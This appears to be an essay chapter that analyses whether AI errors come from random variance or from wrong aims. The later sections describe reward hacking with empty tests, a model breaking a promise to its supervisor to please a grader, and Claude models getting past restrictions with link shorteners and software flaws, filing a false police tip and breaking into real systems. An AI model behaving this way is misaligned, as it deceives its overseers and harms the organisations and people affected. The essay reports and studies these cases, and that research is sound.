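The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities fit its training text well and that there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. It holds even if everything in the training text is true. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

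This explains why the model doesn't know the date, but not why it gives one anyway. For that, Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. They propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

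p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. The right policy now depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess, 30 per cent sure | Guess, 60 per cent sure | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 points (t = 0.9) | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

A nurse who asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a drug is in a situation similar to the one in the bottom row. If the model is 60 per cent sure and states a dose without any warning, its answer is dangerous, even though answering that way is the best policy for the usual tests.

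Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. A student bluffs to get marks, so her answer has a rational explanation, and if a friend asks her the same question over lunch, she can say that she doesn't know. DeepSeek bluffed when someone asked it for a birthday outside any exam and told it to answer only if it knew. If tests during training caused this, the model is like Pollard's driver in Calais, doing what works somewhere else.

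But the argument about tests is a proof about which policy scores best, not an experiment comparing models trained with and without penalties. Stating the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, would at least show whether a model takes it into account. If it does, it should answer less often as the penalty rises. If a model guesses as often when a mistake loses nine points as when it loses none, the value of the guess doesn't explain why it keeps guessing. This resembles the outcome-devaluation test for habit. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass.

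### A faulty test or a missing ability

A model's answer can depend on how a question is worded or how the options are ordered. If a model recommends a treatment when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate, but not when told it has a 10 per cent mortality rate, its recommendations are inconsistent. If a model picks whichever of two drugs is listed first, someone who tries only one order will think it prefers that drug. Swapping the options would show that it has no stable preference between them.

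A test can also hide an ability that a model has. Researchers argued about this in 2025, after *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, fail completely once puzzles become complicated enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at seven or eight (127 or 255 moves).

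The other disputed puzzle was River Crossing. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three actor-agent pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. In a revised version, they dropped those cases but pointed out that models had already failed at three pairs.

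Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases. It solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which are easier than their size suggests because one pair can ferry the others across, a pair at a time. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The impossible cases had therefore made models look worse than they were, but Gemini still failed some of the solvable ones.

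Lawsen also argued that models ran out of tokens, the chunks of text that a model writes. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But this limit would not explain a failure at eight disks, which need only about 2,550. Lawsen answers that models cut long lists short before they reach the limit, and some did write that they were stopping to save space.

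That accounts for unfinished lists but not for wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it still had difficulty at about eight disks.

Lawsen's best evidence came from changing the form of the answer. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and Shojaee and colleagues object that models have probably seen such programs in training. Shojaee and colleagues had also given models the method in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point as before. Both results indicate that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

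L. J. Cohen would call that a failure of performance in someone whose competence is intact. That description doesn't fit well here, because following a long procedure without error is part of what Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure. But whether the failure is one of performance or competence, it seems wrong to call it irrational. Most people who know long multiplication could not multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody considers them less rational for it.

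An error caused by a missing ability can also look sillier than it is. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" each time. Models receive words in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

The puzzle results come from 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced. Wu and colleagues' list of current models in October 2026 includes Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The eight-disk limit from a year earlier doesn't show what these models can do. Anyone who tests them will still need to check that each puzzle has a solution and that the answer fits in the space allowed.

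### Does a history of training excuse a model?

A model's odd answers can be irrational even when we can trace them to its data and rewards. The parity objection to excusing them is that the same reasoning would excuse people. Learning and evolution shaped human judgement, so if we dismiss a model's anchoring as an artefact of training, we must also dismiss a juror's as an artefact of her upbringing and ancestry. But the popular answer about Linda the bank teller breaks a rule of probability, wherever people's shortcut came from.

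I think this objection defeats the claim that a causal history is enough to remove the verdict of irrationality. Some causes do remove it, such as a gust of wind that moves a man's car, because the wind bypasses his mind. But training doesn't bypass the way a model answers questions, because training produced it.

Human shortcuts might be excused because they are usually useful, whereas goblins are useless. But that excuse depends on usefulness rather than history, and it could also apply to models' guessing, which was useful in the tests.

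We should instead ignore where a behaviour came from and ask whether it responds to reasons now. We can test this in a model by giving it a reason to stop and seeing whether it does, just as the Saturday driver has a reason to turn round once he finds the insurance card in his wallet.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems using a marking system with a loophole. The model could write its own test for its program, and the program got full marks if that test ran without crashing, even if the test checked nothing. Before training, the model never exploited the loophole. Afterwards, half of its answers under the training prompt combined a wrong program with an empty test. Under a prompt that forbade the trick, 54 per cent did.

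Other trained behaviour is easier to influence. The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. When given a prompt to refuse them, it accepted 26 per cent.

So the cheating did not respond to the ban, while the harmful compliance partly did. But the cheating may still be open to criticism. We call a deluded man's belief irrational because it doesn't respond to evidence. He differs from a thermostat with a stuck switch because he does respond to evidence on other subjects. The comparison with delusion therefore works only if we also consider the system's surrounding behaviour.

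Under the prompt that forbade cheating, the cheating model still solved 44 per cent of the problems properly, slightly more than before training. Another 54 per cent of its answers cheated, so almost every wrong program came with an empty test. Zhao and colleagues counted only wrong programs as cheating, so it is unclear whether the model also attached empty tests to its correct programs. If it did, the empty test looks like a tic, whereas if it cheated only when it could not solve the problem, the cheating looks more like a policy that depends on what the model can do.

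A model that obeys a ban on cheating may be reacting to a familiar phrase. We could check by giving it a different reason not to cheat, without using the words of the ban. For instance, we could tell it that a person will run the real tests and that empty ones will lose marks. If it then stops cheating, it probably cheated because doing so was to its advantage. That would be a rational explanation, though not a reassuring one. If it stops only when the prompt contains particular words, it is responding to those words as a cue.

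Zhao and colleagues reduced the cheating to 0.2 per cent or less under every prompt they tried. They changed the training to penalise the model for drifting away from its original answers when there was no system prompt. This gave the model no new reason to be honest, so it was more like a mechanical repair. But that doesn't settle whether the cheating was irrational, just as curing a man's delusions with a drug wouldn't show that they had never been irrational.

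For biases, we could apply something like Gilboa's criterion by showing a model both versions of a question together. Suppose the model agrees that a 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent mortality rate describe the same treatment, explains why, and in the same conversation still recommends the treatment under only one description. If the model is the kind of system that can be irrational, this behaviour would be irrational even if the bias came from its pretraining.

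## Random error and wrong aims in AI agents

A model may consistently recommend a treatment under one description but not under another. Other errors vary from run to run. Language models usually pick each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so they can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

The difference between random error and a wrong aim matters more once a model can act. Suppose an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser, deletes a company's customer records. If it does this in nearly every run, it may be rationally pursuing an aim that nobody intended. If it does this in one run out of fifty and makes an unrelated mistake in another, its behaviour may not be explained by any aim.

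### Bias and variance

To measure the difference, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

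error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average.

For a question with options A, B and C, where A is right, we can write the answer A as (1, 0, 0) and the answer B as (0, 1, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from A, so B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. A model that alternates evenly between A and B has an average error of 1. Its average answer is (½, ½, 0), which gives a squared bias of ¼ + ¼ = ½. The squared distance of each answer from that average is also ½, so the variance is ½.

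| What the model answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B half the time, C half the time | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model in the third row is by far the best of the four, which is why it has the highest error-incoherence. If a model gives the wrong answer B with probability q and otherwise gives the right answer A, its error is 2q and its variance is 2q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q, which is how often it is right. The model in the bottom row is never right and its wrong answers vary, but its error-incoherence is only 0.25.

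For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave them similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested the 2025 reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, and 500 programming problems from SWE-bench. The models also answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

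They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, these came from three attempts with each of ten sets of sample questions in the prompt. For the programming problems, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed, so very different programs that passed the same tests counted as the same result.

Their firmest finding is that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the kinds of task they measured. Sonnet 4, for example, switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected almost every time they asked it. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, but an observer who asked only once might conclude that the model wanted to stay switched on, or that it didn't mind, depending on which answer came up.

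The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models did better on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

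In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to suggest that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But a small network may have the right objective and still end up at the wrong point because it can't carry out the procedure, so the fall in bias is weak evidence about aims.

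Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent. The average of E independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but only 1/E of the variance. If we average ten answers from the model that alternates between A and B, the squared bias stays at 0.5 and the variance falls to 0.05, so error-incoherence drops from 0.5 to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the fall in variance using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents because many actions are irreversible. For example, an agent that deletes a customer database can't make further attempts at managing it.

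Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What varied errors do not show

The word "incoherence" can mislead here. A chatbot that tells every customer that a ticket is refundable, and two lines later that it isn't, is incoherent in the ordinary sense, but its error-incoherence is 0 because it makes the same error each time. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 hardly ever goes wrong, yet its error-incoherence is 99.9 per cent, so we couldn't infer from this score that it was bad at pursuing goals.

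Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey that used "incoherent" in a third sense. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But a large company may look incoherent in this sense because it competently pursues many goals at once, which is not random error.

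A low score doesn't show that a model has a wrong aim, either. A model that always picks the first drug in a list may be following a fixed rule, and one that gives the same wrong answer every time may have a false belief or lack some ability.

An agent can vary its behaviour and still have an aim. A burglar may climb through a window one night and pick a lock the next, but he gets into the house both times. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors well also varies her moves, because a predictable player loses. Whether an agent's behaviour looks random therefore depends on what we record. If we suspect an agent is trying to get round its restrictions, we should record whether it succeeds, not which trick it uses.

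Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their method needs a clear target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests to pass, which limits what we can learn from it about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

### Whether long reasoning is to blame

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link between length and error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length, and did the same with the number of actions for programming problems. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

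This comparison holds the question fixed, but it does not rule out another explanation. On some questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument could lead to any of them. Longer attempts at these questions would then produce more varied answers even if long reasoning did not make the model less reliable.

Changing the length of the reasoning on purpose would help to test whether long reasoning itself makes errors more random. Hägele and colleagues did something close to this by raising the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that allows them to think for longer. Error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, though we would expect it to rise if long reasoning were the cause. Perhaps the larger budgets also gave models more chance to notice and correct mistakes, as Hägele and colleagues suggest, and this outweighed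 the harm from thinking longer. Or perhaps attempts that have already gone wrong tend to run longer, in which case the mistakes lead to the long reasoning.

### Three ways to delete the wrong file

An agent's varying errors can have different causes. Suppose a manager tells an agent at the start of a long job to keep all customer records from before 2020, and several hours later the agent deletes them. The instruction may have lost its influence as thousands of lines of other text piled up. Or the agent may have fully considered the instruction but given it too little weight compared with finishing the job. If the manager had never mentioned the records, the agent might have deleted them because it didn't open a file or ask a question that would have shown they mattered.

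Two changes to the job could help separate these causes. The first is to repeat the instruction just before the agent decides what to delete. If it now keeps the records, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If it still deletes them, the second change is to give it an explicit way to ask for more information before any risky step. If it asks and then keeps the records, it had failed to look for information it needed. Any failures that persist after both changes may come from wrong values. Nobody appears to have run this proposed test on the failures that Hägele and colleagues collected.

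Anyone who does run the test will need to repeat each version many times. An agent that deletes the records in 30 per cent of runs will keep them in 70 per cent without a reminder, so one good result after a reminder is weak evidence that the reminder worked. Besides restoring information, the reminder tells the agent that somebody cares about the records now, which might be enough to stop an agent that had remembered the instruction all along and was ignoring it. A useful comparison would be an equally prominent reminder of an instruction unrelated to the records.

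Some of the remaining failures will come from missing abilities or chance rather than wrong values. Wrong values should tend to produce the same failure each time, which would show up as bias. They would add to the variance mainly if two values conflicted and the agent resolved the conflict differently between runs.

Lost context is also a better explanation for long tasks than for short ones. A programming agent may take dozens of steps after reading its instructions, but a multiple-choice question is usually short, so a model has less to lose track of.

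### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns an aim that matched the intended one in training, and competently pursues it in new situations where the two aims lead to different behaviour. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

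An agent that does this consistently has a large bias if we judge it by whether it gets the coin. But if it is trying to reach the end of the level, it is choosing sensible actions for that goal, and the mistake is in the goal it learned.

But the agent may have no goal and may only have learned to move right. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a much cruder one that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and the crude one in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. These figures give little evidence of whether an agent is trying to reach the end or following a rule about which button to press.

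We could test whether an agent is trying to reach the end of a level or only moving right by building a level where the route to the end starts with a few steps left. An agent trying to reach the end should take those steps, while one that only moves right would push against the obstacle. *CoinRun* shows its trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. This looks like a fixed rule of moving right, but it is also consistent with trying to reach the end, because an agent with that aim would already have achieved it and have nothing left to do.

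The coin had some effect on the behaviour of the agents in the 2021 experiments. To estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would touch it by luck, the researchers recorded how often their agents would have hit an invisible one. Even agents trained only with the coin at the far right missed the real coin less often than the invisible one. "It wants to go right" is therefore too simple a description of what they had learned.

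The limited training levels evidently caused the behaviour, because changing them changed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, as the designers intended, but learned something else. With ChatGPT's goblins, the reward itself favoured the unwanted behaviour. Hägele and colleagues count both as bias but treat them separately. Better training should bring a model closer to whatever its reward favours, which would reduce the first kind of error but not the second. They therefore worry that faulty rewards will come to account for most of the error in settings where developers specify the reward badly. They believe their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind, so we can't judge from their results how common it is elsewhere.

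### Changing what a model believes

A wrong aim is harder to detect when the aim is to please the grader. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be the program that scores the model's answers in training, or a later test or monitor. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same things.

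Occasionally the difference between random error and a wrong aim is plain. The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

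One answer proves little, and a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test and behave accordingly. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs through further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of a model learned, for example, that graders reward double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If D is the share of programs that mostly use double quotation marks, the measure is

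D when the grader prefers double and the leadership single − D when the grader prefers single and the leadership double.

If the first share is 70 per cent and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. (Højmark and colleagues often convert the shares to log-odds, so that differences near 0 or 100 per cent don't look misleadingly small.)

The two authorities' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and models inferred that the others probably shared it. A model that writes double quotation marks after learning that the grader likes them might then be trying to please its user, whom it expects to like them too.

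The most striking result concerns promises. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished | Gap |
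|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

The late version had been breaking its promise about 87 per cent of the time. That rate changed little when it learned that the leadership wanted honesty, but it almost stopped breaking the promise when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

This is better evidence of an aim than the coin agent's behaviour, because the researchers changed one of the model's beliefs and its behaviour changed accordingly, just as the Saturday driver turns round when he finds his insurance card in his wallet. The evidence still relies on assumptions, since any behaviour can fit any reward if we assume a suitable planner, but the assumption that a model acts on its beliefs to pursue its aims is fairly modest.

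The invented documents might have made graders more vivid than company leaders, but both versions of o3 trained on the same kinds of document, so this alone doesn't explain why the gap grew. The late version might have learned more from the documents, but in tests of coding style, the grader's advantage tended to grow during training, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed fairly flat. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority for each model.

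The o3 versions came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so we can't infer from the figures how often OpenAI's released model would break a promise. The measure also doesn't show why a model cares about its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or want it because a low score could lead developers to change its other aims. Similarly, an employee may flatter his boss because he enjoys her good opinion or because he wants her job, and in either case he will behave the same way until she no longer has power over him.

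A model that cheats on a test is not necessarily a reward-seeker. According to the blog post, a model might add a line that skips any difficult test because this worked in training, without representing the grader. The cheating would then be a training artefact with a non-rational explanation. Models that cheat in more varied ways are more likely to be reward-seekers. The method gave an average gap of 33 points for an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat.

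### Workarounds and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its model Claude, most of which look purposeful. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. These workarounds probably have a rational explanation, since an agent trying to reach a blocked page has a reason to use a link shortener and one acting at random would be unlikely to choose it. Claude may have been pursuing its assigned task with too little regard for the restrictions, rather than pursuing an aim of its own. The fourth kind, submitting a sensitive form, is harder to classify. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia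 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, under rules that barred purchases and destructive submissions but not forms in general. It submitted a false tip, telling the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Filling in a form fits the assignment, so a gap in the rules explains the submission better than a wrong aim or random error does.

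A false belief may explain some earlier and more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Breaking into a practice target is reasonable in such a test. The false belief explains a break-in less well if the model came across signs that the target was real and carried on anyway.
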